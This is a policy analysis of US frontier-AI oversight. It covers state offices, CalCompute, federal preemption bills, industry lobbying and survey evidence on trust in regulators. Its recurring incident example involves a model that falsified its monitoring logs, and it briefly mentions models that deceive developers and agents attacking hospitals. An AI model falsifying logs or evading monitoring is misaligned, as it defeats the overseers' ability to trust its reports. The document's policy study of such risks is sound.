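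Officials also move to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. The Carnegie study of California's approach was co-written by someone who has joined the emergency office and someone who works at Anthropic. The emergency office gains someone who already knows the subject, and a former official can explain to a laboratory what regulators need. But officials may go easy on a company they hope to join.

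The proposed AI Safety Commission's five-year ban on joining a regulated company may be reasonable for a commissioner with the power to delay a model. But it would shut a 30-year-old engineer out of most of the best jobs in the field after a few years of public service, and few engineers would accept that. A one-year wait, plus a permanent ban on handling matters they worked on in government, would deter fewer recruits.

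Shares are harder to deal with because a recruit from a privately held laboratory may own millions of dollars' worth that they can't easily sell. The recruit could stay out of that company's cases, but if the office oversees only a handful of developers, it might lose its best engineer for a quarter of its work. The office might have to accept these recusals at first or let recruits place their shares in a blind trust, although a trust is less convincing when the owner knows exactly what is in it.

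### CalCompute and safety testing

CalCompute, the public computing cluster planned under SB 53, could supply some of the computing power for tests. The law's text on CounselStack calls for a "fully owned and hosted" cloud platform, with staff to run it and help its users. The platform would belong to the University of California if possible.

The consortium that is supposed to plan the cluster can't begin work until the legislature funds it. The Government Operations Agency estimated that the consortium would cost $2.5 million. In May 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, reported that nobody had been appointed to the consortium. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *General Fund Discretionary Spending in the 2026‑27 Spending Plan* (2026) includes no money for CalCompute. The consortium's report is due on January 1, 2027, and will almost certainly be late.

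Under SB 1047's early text, CalCompute would mainly have supported research into using AI safely and securely. SB 53 emphasizes public-benefit research and wider access to computing. Safe AI is still among its aims, and the legislature's analysis mentions safety testing, but the law reserves no computing time for such tests and none of the consortium's 14 seats for the emergency office or the attorney general. The consortium must recommend rules for using the cluster, including a process for choosing users and projects, so it could propose setting aside a share for tests.

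CalCompute would be most useful for models whose weights anyone can download. Testers could run these models without asking the developer, and retrain them to see how easily someone could remove their safeguards. Running a model on 64 chips for 30 days would cost about $92,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Testers could also build simulated company networks there, properly cut off from the internet, to see what AI agents try to attack.

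CalCompute would be much less useful for testing the closed models that most concern the state. Testers normally access these models through the developer's own computers. Moving the weights to CalCompute would let testers work without the developer watching, but a cluster shared with students and startups is a poor place to store weights that foreign governments would like to steal. The state would need a separate, heavily protected section, and developers would probably still refuse unless a law required them to cooperate.

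Other governments have spent far more on public computing. The UC CalCompute Coalition lists $400 million for New York's Empire AI, a university consortium, and £300 million for a British research network. California's universities are also considering their own data centers, mostly as a cheaper and more private alternative to commercial chatbots. The University of California has made no formal proposal, according to KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026).

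California could start testing without waiting for any of this by renting chips from a cloud company. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million would rent 57 chips around the clock for a year. The state would need to choose the company carefully, since Google both rents out computing and builds frontier models, and Google shouldn't host tests of its own products.

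## Cooperation among states, the federal government and AI companies

State oversight offices with only a few AI specialists could do more by sharing them. California, New York and Illinois have made this easier by defining frontier models, catastrophic risk and reportable incidents in nearly the same words, although each still runs its own reporting system. Before the states arrange to share specialists, Congress may decide how much they can regulate. Two federal proposals from summer 2026 would have blocked many of the states' current rules, while three newer ones would let states keep laws stricter than the federal standard.

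### How the state laws fit together

New York copied California's definitions when it rewrote the RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois did much the same in July. CSIS sees signs of a wider consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

The state laws could easily diverge again. If California passes AB 1, its computing threshold will fall to 10^25 operations while New York and Illinois stay at 10^26. A developer whose largest model used 5 × 10^25 operations would then have duties in California alone. DIGIT probably couldn't match California's threshold by regulation. The mismatch might still be worth accepting, since a developer that satisfies the strictest state will usually satisfy the others.

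SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting incidents are at least as strict as California's. A developer that tells the office it will follow the federal document meets its California reporting duty by doing so, and breaks California law if it doesn't. This could give legal force to federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary.

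A federal standard that California's office designates doesn't have to require reports to the state, so a developer could send its report to the federal government and the office might never see it. This hasn't mattered yet because Congress has passed no reporting law for frontier developers. Before designating any federal standard, the office should get the federal government to agree to forward the reports.

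States can also share reports with each other. DIGIT may send incident reports and quarterly summaries to other government bodies, so Narayan argued in 2026 that New York could share them nationwide without a new law. California's statute allows its office to send reports to the federal government and to "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own agencies. It might therefore be easier for New York to send reports to California than for California to send them to New York. A state receiving a report would also have to check that its own public records law keeps the copy secret.

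State insurance regulators already coordinate on AI through their national association, which adopted a model bulletin in December 2023 on how insurers should manage their use of AI. Roughly half the states have issued it. New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT, wrote its own guidance instead. States could adopt a common form for reporting frontier AI incidents in the same way, but any state could still write its own.

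### One incident in three states

In the earlier example, a company's engineers discover falsified monitoring logs at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, and conclude that they must report them. The company must file three reports with four offices.

| State | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York | DIGIT | 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4 |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4 |
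| California | Office of Emergency Services | March 16 |

If each report took 20 hours of work at $300 an hour, filing one shared form instead of three separate ones would save $12,000, a trivial amount for a company earning $2 billion a year.

Officials would gain more from a single record that all the offices could read and that the company had to correct as it learned more. Suppose the company tells New York on March 4 that the model falsified two days of logs. By March 16 it has found six weeks of false logs, and it reports that to California. New York doesn't require an update, so without the shared record DIGIT might go on believing the first account.

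*Mutual recognition*, in which one state accepts a report filed in another, would work in only one direction. California could accept a New York report because New York's deadline is shorter, but New York couldn't accept a California report filed on March 16 without giving up its 72-hour rule. California's legislature would have to change the law to allow this, since SB 53's equivalence rule covers only federal standards.

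A joint board could share staff as well as paperwork. At $450,000 per specialist, including equipment and other costs, a state that spent $1.5 million a year could afford three. Three such states could together afford ten, enough for a biologist, several security experts and engineers who have tested frontier models. If it took two weeks to work out why the logs were false, one team could do the work instead of three separate offices.

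The Constitution requires Congress to consent to some agreements between states. In *U.S. Steel Corp. v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed a joint tax body without that consent, partly because each state kept its own powers and could leave. A joint AI board that analyzed reports and left enforcement to each state would probably be allowed without consent on the same grounds, but one that could shut down a model would be much easier to challenge.

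The main argument against a joint board is that when two offices study a report separately, one may notice what the other missed. But an office without specialists is unlikely to catch much, so pooling specialists on one board seems better, provided that each state's attorney general can still sue when the board finds no problem.

### What a presidential order can do to state law

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. He asked White House officials to draft a federal bill to override such laws.

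The order could not cancel any state law by itself. A president can direct federal officials, but a developer must still obey SB 53 until a federal statute or a valid agency regulation authorized by Congress displaces it, or a court strikes it down. The threat to withhold money is also limited, because a president needs authority from Congress to attach new conditions to a grant.

SB 53 was still in force a year later, and New York and Illinois enacted their current laws after the order. The task force does not appear to have sued over any of the three laws. A lawsuit is still possible, but the administration's position has changed. In *Congress Should Do Something*, written for LawAI, Bullock (2026) says the White House dealt with AI safety mainly by trying to preempt state laws, until Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 began to change the debate.

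By October, the White House had set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). In December, it gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer newsletter). Government lawyers would now find it awkward to argue in court that Illinois's audits are an unreasonable burden.

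The task force will most likely argue from interstate commerce. Courts have long held that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or place a burden on interstate trade that clearly outweighs the local benefit. SB 53 treats a developer from Texas the same as one from San Francisco, and its paperwork costs little compared with training a frontier model.

The Supreme Court made state laws that affect companies in other states easier to defend in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The justices rejected the argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it controls how companies behave elsewhere. Requiring a safety report from an AI company seems less intrusive than requiring farmers to rebuild their barns.

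The commerce argument gets stronger as a state's powers grow. A company based in Seattle that trains its models in Texas could claim that SB 27's cap on computing for research regulates work done entirely outside California. California would reply that the finished model can harm Californians wherever the company trained it. A court could accept California's reporting duties and still reject the cap. Aligned state laws are also easier to defend, because a company has a better case when two states make demands it cannot meet at the same time.

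In December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. It argued mainly that the law would force it to speak and would destroy the value of its trade secrets. A developer could make the same arguments against a requirement to publish a safety framework, although all three states let companies remove trade secrets first.

### The summer bills and preemption

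Congress can displace state law, but it has struggled to agree on how. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from making, keeping or enforcing any law that specifically regulated the development of an AI model. It would have left in place general laws and rules about how people use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the draft to most affect the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and warned that many other laws don't separate development from use. A law on chatbots for children, for example,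 might require a company to retrain its model.

In return, the draft would have created federal versions of the states' main rules. Developers would have published safety frameworks and reported incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within 15 days. Large developers would have needed a review by a federally licensed verifier every six months. The draft's definition of an incident was broader than California's in one way, because it didn't require that anyone be hurt, but it left out models that deceive their developers. The company with the falsified logs might have had no duty to tell anyone, because the federal rule didn't cover deception and the draft would have suspended the state rules that did.

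The three-year limit on the ban would have helped states less than it seems. DIGIT would have had little to do until the ban expired, and its few specialists would probably have left. A state can reinstate a law on a set date much more easily than it can rebuild a team. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

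Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced as H.R. 9925. Its sponsors wanted uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text set no end date for preemption, but it named three subjects on which states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting.

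The clause seems to have covered state duties already in force. The bill said that states could not "adopt or enforce" such requirements, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the clause. A state might still have argued in court that existing duties were not "new".

The three subjects cover most of what state oversight bodies do now, but not whistleblowers, emergency shutdowns or limits on computing for research. On a literal reading of the bill, California could have lost its incident reports and still passed AB 1's emergency orders and SB 27's computing cap. The bill would have made its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but that rule didn't apply to states. A developer would surely have argued that a separate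 state order interfered with the federal system, and a judge might have agreed.

### What state attorneys general would have gained

The July bill would have shifted state oversight from agencies to attorneys general. In the example of the falsified logs, the company would have sent one report to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department by 9 a.m. on March 4. Any state attorney general who had opted in would also have received it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) did not give DIGIT or California's Office of Emergency Services the right to receive the report, so each would have had to ask its state's attorney general for a copy.

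The bill would have given attorneys general better information than most get now. It counted any loss of control over a model or unauthorized access to its weights as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. That would probably have covered some of the 2026 break-ins that fall outside the state definitions. Commerce could also have required more detail than the short statements that California accepts.

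The penalties were also larger. A developer could have owed up to $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could have sued to collect. A company that hid an incident for 30 days would have risked $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

The federal government would still have controlled the lawsuits. If the US attorney general sued first, no state could have filed a case over the same violation while the federal one continued. If a state sued first, a later federal lawsuit would have paused the state's case, which could have resumed only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the violation. A lenient federal settlement might therefore have ended a stricter state case. Letting states continue their cases unless the federal penalty was at least as large as theirs could have reduced that risk.

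Preemption would have harmed states most in the future. AB 1's one-hour warnings and state-assigned evaluators would have conflicted with the ban on new reporting and verification duties. If the federal rules had proved too weak, states would have had to wait for Congress to fix them.

### The federal floor in the newer bills

The July bill did not advance quickly. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators were working on a separate draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Hashim and Irwin wrote that a reported bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, presumably the same draft, was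 a long way from a deal.

On November 19, 2026, the day after California published its report on emergency shutdowns, Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that made the federal rules a minimum and let states add stronger requirements. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026), also from Transformer, reports that the revision adds recursive self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, which suggests that the earlier version was bipartisan partly because it preempted state law.

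Two other bills take the same position on state law. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require federal approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to outsiders. Like SB 27, it would let regulators limit how fast a company's models grow more capable.

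| Proposal | What the federal government would do | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Receive incident reports and license verifiers | Laws on the use of AI; no laws specifically on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Require audits and verification, and suspend models in an emergency | Lawsuits and access to reports for attorneys general; no new duties on disclosure, audits or incidents |
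| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Set up evaluations and block dangerous models, without binding safety standards | Stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | Approve models before release, using independent verifiers | Stronger state laws |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Set safety standards, test models and halt dangerous ones | Stronger state laws |

A federal minimum standard is hard to apply when a state law is stricter in one way and looser in another. California's SB 53, for example, gives developers 15 days to report an incident, which would be too slow under a 72-hour federal rule, but it also protects whistleblowers. The simplest solution is to require developers to follow both laws and let them file one report for both governments when the required contents match.

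State laws would also matter while the federal system was starting up. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three newer bills, but they criticize it because most of its measures would take 18 months to apply. If it became law in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but the states would have the more detailed rules until the other measures applied.

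None of these bills is law, and any that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, will expire with the current Congress. Democrats will then control Congress and could reintroduce the newer versions. President Trump could veto them, so a law will probably need Republican support, and preemption may return as part of a bargain.

### One national regulator or many state bodies

The best argument for a national regulator is that expertise is scarce and there are very few companies to oversee, so one strong federal team could learn more than a dozen weak state teams. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed federal framework, puts the number of frontier laboratories at about five. It suggests that with so few laboratories, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private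 assessors.

A federal regulator has clearer authority than a state regulator to act across the country. If AI agents running in Texas attack hospitals in Ohio, a federal order avoids the question of whether California may regulate conduct in either state. Federal officials can compare a company's report with classified intelligence, and they can negotiate with other countries over limits on AI. They also answer to voters in the 47 states that have no frontier law of their own.

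Most of this supports creating a federal regulator but doesn't justify preempting state law. Federal testers can share their findings with states that enforce their own laws. Preemption would be justified only if state rules would also interfere with federal regulation. That argument is fairly convincing for orders to stop a model, since two governments might give a company conflicting instructions during an emergency. It is much less convincing for incident reports, where the extra cost in the example was only $12,000.

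The failure of a single regulator can also weaken oversight in every state at once. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a federal testing requirement is only as strong as the agency's staff and tools. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have chosen the official in charge and decided on emergency orders. A president who wanted light oversight could have achieved it by appointing one sympathetic person. With state bodies in place, a developer would have to win over several governments.

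States have also tested ideas that Congress later borrowed. The July bill required large developers to hire an auditor every year, as Illinois law does, and to report incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing one had occurred. It also copied New York's rule on listing private owners with a stake of 5 percent or more. If Congress had preempted state frontier laws in 2025, the bill's drafters would have had fewer state laws to draw on.

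States currently have an advantage in speed. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim et al.) argues that states may be the best hope for quick and decisive action. But acting quickly can lead to mistakes. A badly drafted cap on computing, for example, could slow safety research across the industry.

California also has a conflict of interest, because it oversees most of the frontier developers and will lose tax revenue if they do badly. The state taxes its residents' gains on shares, and Anthropic went public in November at a value of $1.3 trillion. New York and Illinois have less money at stake, which is another reason not to leave oversight to one state.

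The arguments favor a federal floor, under which the federal government would handle testing and most emergency orders, and state attorneys general could enforce the rules. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organizations asked Senate leaders for a strong floor that states could build on, standards set by the government, and mandatory independent audits. Until Congress creates a regulator that can act in an emergency, states have good reason to keep developing their own powers.

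### What the companies want

AI companies generally prefer one set of rules, but they disagree about how strict it should be and who should write it. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice. SB 53's equivalence rule is much narrower because it covers only incident reporting and requires the federal standard to be as strict as California's.

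OpenAI has since promoted what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass closely matching laws that can serve as a national standard and guide Congress. The three frontier laws already work much like this. The approach is a reasonable way to avoid conflicting rules, but it discourages any state from being the first to adopt stronger ones. For example, California might have to delay emergency shutdown orders until both New York and Illinois were ready for them.

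Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, but its own proposal for Congress drew criticism a year later, after Politico published a leaked draft that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now. Hashim wants strong regulation, so the judgment isn't neutral. Still, the episode shows that a company's general support for a federal law is weak evidence of which provisions it would accept.

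Organizations that hope to work under a new law also have an interest in it. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, praised the July FRONTIER Act for creating a competitive market of verifiers. Fathom had hoped to become a certifier under California's SB 813, and the federal bill would have required the largest developers to hire one.

Much of the political money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes what it sees as excessive state regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its early backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committee for state races in California.

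Anthropic spent on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. A company may sincerely want regulation and still hope that the candidates it helps will listen to its views on the details, so state officials should be as careful with money from companies that favor regulation as with money from those that oppose it.

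Spending against a bill's sponsor can influence legislators who are never targeted. A state senator in Michigan or Massachusetts who is considering a frontier AI bill now has to think about whether it could attract a well-funded opponent. That pressure is likely to grow. In its reporting on the 2028 election, which Hashim and colleagues summarize, Transformer expects AI campaign money to far exceed what the companies and their allies spent in the 2026 midterms.

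## What an oversight body does to trust

State politicians often defend AI oversight as a way to build trust. The Governor of California's press release *What they are saying* (2026) collects reactions to the state's November report. In it, governor-elect Xavier Becerra argues that AI can do extraordinary things only if people trust it, and that this trust "is earned through verification, not pinky promises." Most Americans don't trust AI companies or the federal government to handle AI well, and large majorities want outside checks. There is much less evidence that creating an oversight body increases their trust.

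### Whose trust, and in what

An oversight body needs three groups to trust it. The public wants to know that someone competent is checking the developers. Companies want officials to keep their secrets and hold competitors to the same rules. Employees who notice something dangerous want their reports to lead to action without ending their careers.

The public's trust in an oversight body may not match how trustworthy it is. People can trust an office that misses every dangerous model, or ignore one that does excellent work. Misplaced trust can be worse than none. For example, a hospital might skip its own tests of a model because New York has an AI oversight office, DIGIT, when DIGIT has only read the developer's summary. Patients would be safer if the hospital had not relied on DIGIT. Newsom raised a similar concern when he vetoed SB 1047, partly because it could create a "false sense of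 security."

| Whose trust | What could raise it | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| The public's | Members whom companies can't influence, published findings, fines that people hear about | Capture by the industry, secrecy, no visible action after an incident |
| Companies' | Secure files, published criteria, equal treatment of every developer | A leak, enforcement aimed at a governor's critics, officials who leave to join a competitor |
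| Employees' | Protection from retaliation, an answer to each report | Silence, or a hint to the employer about who complained |

Companies like confidentiality, but it leaves the public with little to judge an oversight body by. The body could ease this conflict without revealing trade secrets by publishing facts about its own work, such as how many reports it received, how long it took to review them and how often it demanded more information.

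Developers' approval of an oversight board is a poor sign that the board is trustworthy, since a developer may praise a regulator for asking few questions. But a board that developers distrust will learn less from them, because they decide how much to reveal in their quarterly risk summaries. After one leak, their lawyers would probably cut every summary to the legal minimum.

American aviation has a good example of a body that earned the trust of people with something to report. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began asking pilots to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, but it could also suspend their licenses. The next year NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports promptly. Pilots and other aviation workers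 have since filed well over a million reports.

Removing names protects pilots because there are so many of them. If only six engineers worked on a model, their employer could easily guess which one had complained, so AI workers depend more on legal protection from retaliation than pilots do. They also need to see that complaints lead to results. From January 2027, California's attorney general must produce an annual, anonymized report on the whistleblower complaints the office has reviewed, but SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to tell employees what happened to their own complaints.

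### Survey evidence from 2025 and 2026

The Pew Research Center study *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) found that 67 percent of US adults had little or no confidence in the federal government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Fifty-nine percent lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

The government figure combines opposite shifts among Democrats and Republicans. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, the share of Democrats without confidence in the government rose from 54 to 74 percent between the two surveys, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 61 percent. In the meantime, Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president and changed federal AI policy, so Democrats may have been judging the policy as well as the president. DIGIT could face the same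 problem, because the governor appoints its superintendent and voters may trust the office only when they like the governor. Fixed terms might help, but only if voters knew about them.

Small changes in wording can change these results substantially. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 47 percent of people trusted the US little or not at all to regulate AI effectively, while 44 percent trusted it a lot or some. The Next Web appears to date that question to March 2025. Some of the 20-point gap between 47 and 67 percent may reflect a real change, but much of it could come from asking about "trust" in one survey and "confidence" in the other. On a Fox News question that stayed comparable over time, confidence that the federal government could properly regulate AI fell only three points, from 39 percent in 2023 to 36 percent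 in January 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. A lawyer quoted by Newsweek in December 2026 was more pessimistic and thought public trust in AI was "perhaps" at an all-time low. Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI, however, and people may feel differently about the few companies that build frontier models.

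Californians trust their state government only slightly more than the federal government to control AI. In TechEquity's *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025), 35 percent trusted the state to do so and 59 percent didn't, compared with 32 and 64 percent for the federal government. *California AI Compass*, a longer account of the same survey by the polling firm Diffusion, calls the state's nine-point advantage significant. That advantage is in net trust (trust minus distrust), while the share who trust the state is only three points higher.

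The focus groups run alongside this survey are more useful than the survey itself for designing an oversight body. One participant feared that big corporations would "control whatever commission we set up." Others wanted to stop policymakers from owning shares in companies affected by AI, and one expected companies to keep breaking the law whenever a violation earned more than the fine. The groups were small and run for an advocacy organization that wants stronger rules, so they can't show how common such views are. But the participants identified real weaknesses, such as SB 53's small fines.

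Poll results are mixed on whether states should lead. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 52 percent of respondents nationally preferred the federal government to take the lead. In DHM Research's *Californians are using AI at work but still doubt its payoff* (2026), 42 percent wanted the state to lead even if its rules differed from federal ones, and 38 percent preferred national rules. That poll sampled only 500 people, so the four-point gap could easily be chance. The advocacy group Public Citizen cites a poll in which 53 percent of likely voters trusted "state and local leaders" more than "politicians in Congress" on AI. If pollsters used those words, the question favored the states, since "leaders" sounds better than "politicians."

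Support for outside checks is much stronger than trust in any particular government. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 percent would let the federal government block a risky one. These figures probably overstate how settled people's opinions are, because the published results for a question about disclosure in the same set have no "not sure" category. When Verasight asked who should win a safety dispute and included "not sure" as an option, 49 percent chose the government, 16 percent chose the companies and 35 percent were not sure. Still, a majority (53 percent) strongly supported independent review.

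Some people who distrust AI companies still want them to help write the rules. The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) found that 59 percent of Californians didn't trust companies to protect their personal data when building and using AI, while 72 percent agreed that organizations investing in AI should help write guidelines for its safe use. At least 31 percent must therefore hold both views. That fits an oversight body in which companies provide expertise and perhaps hold a seat or two, but can't decide the outcome.

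| Survey | Sample and dates | Commissioned or run by | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 17–23, 2026 | Pew Research Center | Confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 US citizens, February 17–March 20, 2026 | University of Pennsylvania center | Whether federal or state governments should take the lead |
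| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 18–19, 2026 | Verasight | Support for requiring third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment |
| TechEquity | 1,400 Californians, April 29–May 8, 2025 | TechEquity | Trust in state and federal government to control AI |
| Klaus and colleagues | 1,601 Californians, June 27–July 24, 2025 | Carnegie California, with an Omidyar Network grant | Whether government should require safety tests and a plan to prevent harm (77 percent agreed) |
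| DHM Research | 500 Californians, April 3–13, 2026 | DHM Research | Whether California should lead or leave the rules to national government |

All six surveys ended before July 30, 2026, when Anthropic began disclosing its models' break-ins, so support for oversight may have grown since. None of these questions was about DIGIT or a state AI board. The answers show that people want somebody to check the companies, but not whether they would trust the body that did it.

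### Regulators of food and nuclear power

No study appears to have measured trust in frontier AI before and after a state created an oversight body, and DIGIT is too new for such a study. Research on other technologies gives some idea of what to expect.

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic published an experiment in which college students read imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant and rated how much each would change their trust in its managers. Bad news changed trust much more than good news did. The only good news that raised trust substantially was the creation of an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. California's vetoed board had neither this kind of membership nor shutdown power, and AB 1 would provide only the shutdown power.

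Slovic's result is encouraging for supporters of a strong board, but the students were reacting to an announcement and didn't see the board miss a fault or spend a year arguing. The result also may not carry over to frontier models, because a nuclear plant has neighbors who can sit on its board, while a frontier model can affect people anywhere.

Britain created an oversight body after the crisis over mad cow disease. Ministers had assured people for years that British beef was safe, but in 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably killed people. The agriculture ministry had been responsible for both supporting farmers and protecting consumers. In 2000 the government moved responsibility for food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, which held its board meetings in public. An official review in 2005 found that most people it consulted thought the agency had made progress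 in gaining public confidence.

The disease was also disappearing from British cattle during those years, so the agency doesn't deserve all the credit. The case supports separating the job of protecting the public from the job of promoting an industry. California's governor has both jobs, because the state depends heavily on tax revenue from technology companies.

The United States also separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation, with a worse result. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975. The separation did not make the new commission an adequate regulator. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential commission strongly criticized the regulator. Public support for building nuclear plants fell.

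Trust in a regulator may also depend less on the regulator than its designers hope. In 2005 Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon used British survey data to test whether trust in the regulation of genetically modified food shaped people's views of the food. The data better fit the reverse explanation, that people's general attitude toward the food shaped how much they trusted its regulators. If attitudes toward AI work the same way, a New Yorker who dislikes AI will probably distrust DIGIT whatever it does. But the evidence was correlational and can't rule out that a visible success or failure would change some minds.

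### Two models of users, developers and regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses evolutionary game theory to study how developers would respond if people trusted a regulator more, which surveys can't show. The model has three groups of players, who gradually copy whichever behavior earns the most. Users either trust and adopt an AI system or avoid it. Developers build either safe systems or cheaper, unsafe ones. Regulators either enforce the rules or save the cost of enforcement.

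The table shows each group's payoff when users adopt an AI system. Most of the numbers come from the researchers. Adoption of a safe system is worth 4 to each group. Safety lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and enforcement lowers the regulator's by 0.5. Punishing an unsafe developer lowers the developer's payoff by 1.5 and the regulator's by another 0.5. The loss of 2 for users of an unsafe system is an illustrative value added here, because the model allows many values.

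| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Doesn't enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Doesn't enforce | −2 | 4 | 4 |

The regulator always earns more by not enforcing. Its gain from enforcing is −*c* − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*, where *c* is the cost of enforcement, *x* the share of users who adopt, *y* the share of developers who are safe and *v* the cost of punishing an unsafe one, and neither term can be positive. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, developers become unsafe to save money, and users who would lose from an unsafe system leave. Heavier fines don't prevent this, because regulators who have stopped enforcing don't impose them.

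Paying regulators for each unsafe developer they catch helps only some of the time. Once most developers are safe, regulators have few unsafe ones left to catch, so enforcement is no longer profitable and unsafe developers return. This is another reason not to fund an oversight body from fines.

The model works out better when users adopt AI only if the regulator has a reputation for enforcing. A regulator that doesn't enforce then earns nothing instead of 4, while one that does still earns 3.5, so enforcement and safety both become worthwhile. But if enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, a regulator that enforces loses 1 and stops. Alalawi and colleagues conclude that governments should make regulation cheaper, for example by building their own capacity to test models, and help users tell effective regulators from ineffective ones.

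This model differs from a state office in important ways. The model's regulator loses income when users stop adopting AI, but the state budget funds the California Office of Emergency Services whether or not anyone uses a chatbot. Pressure would have to come from voters instead, and few of them follow the work of an emergency office. Users also need to know how good the regulator is, but New York doesn't have to publish DIGIT's annual report. The biggest difference is that the model gives people who don't adopt AI a payoff of zero, which assumes that staying away keeps them safe, when someone who has never used a chatbot can still be in a hospital that AI agents attack.

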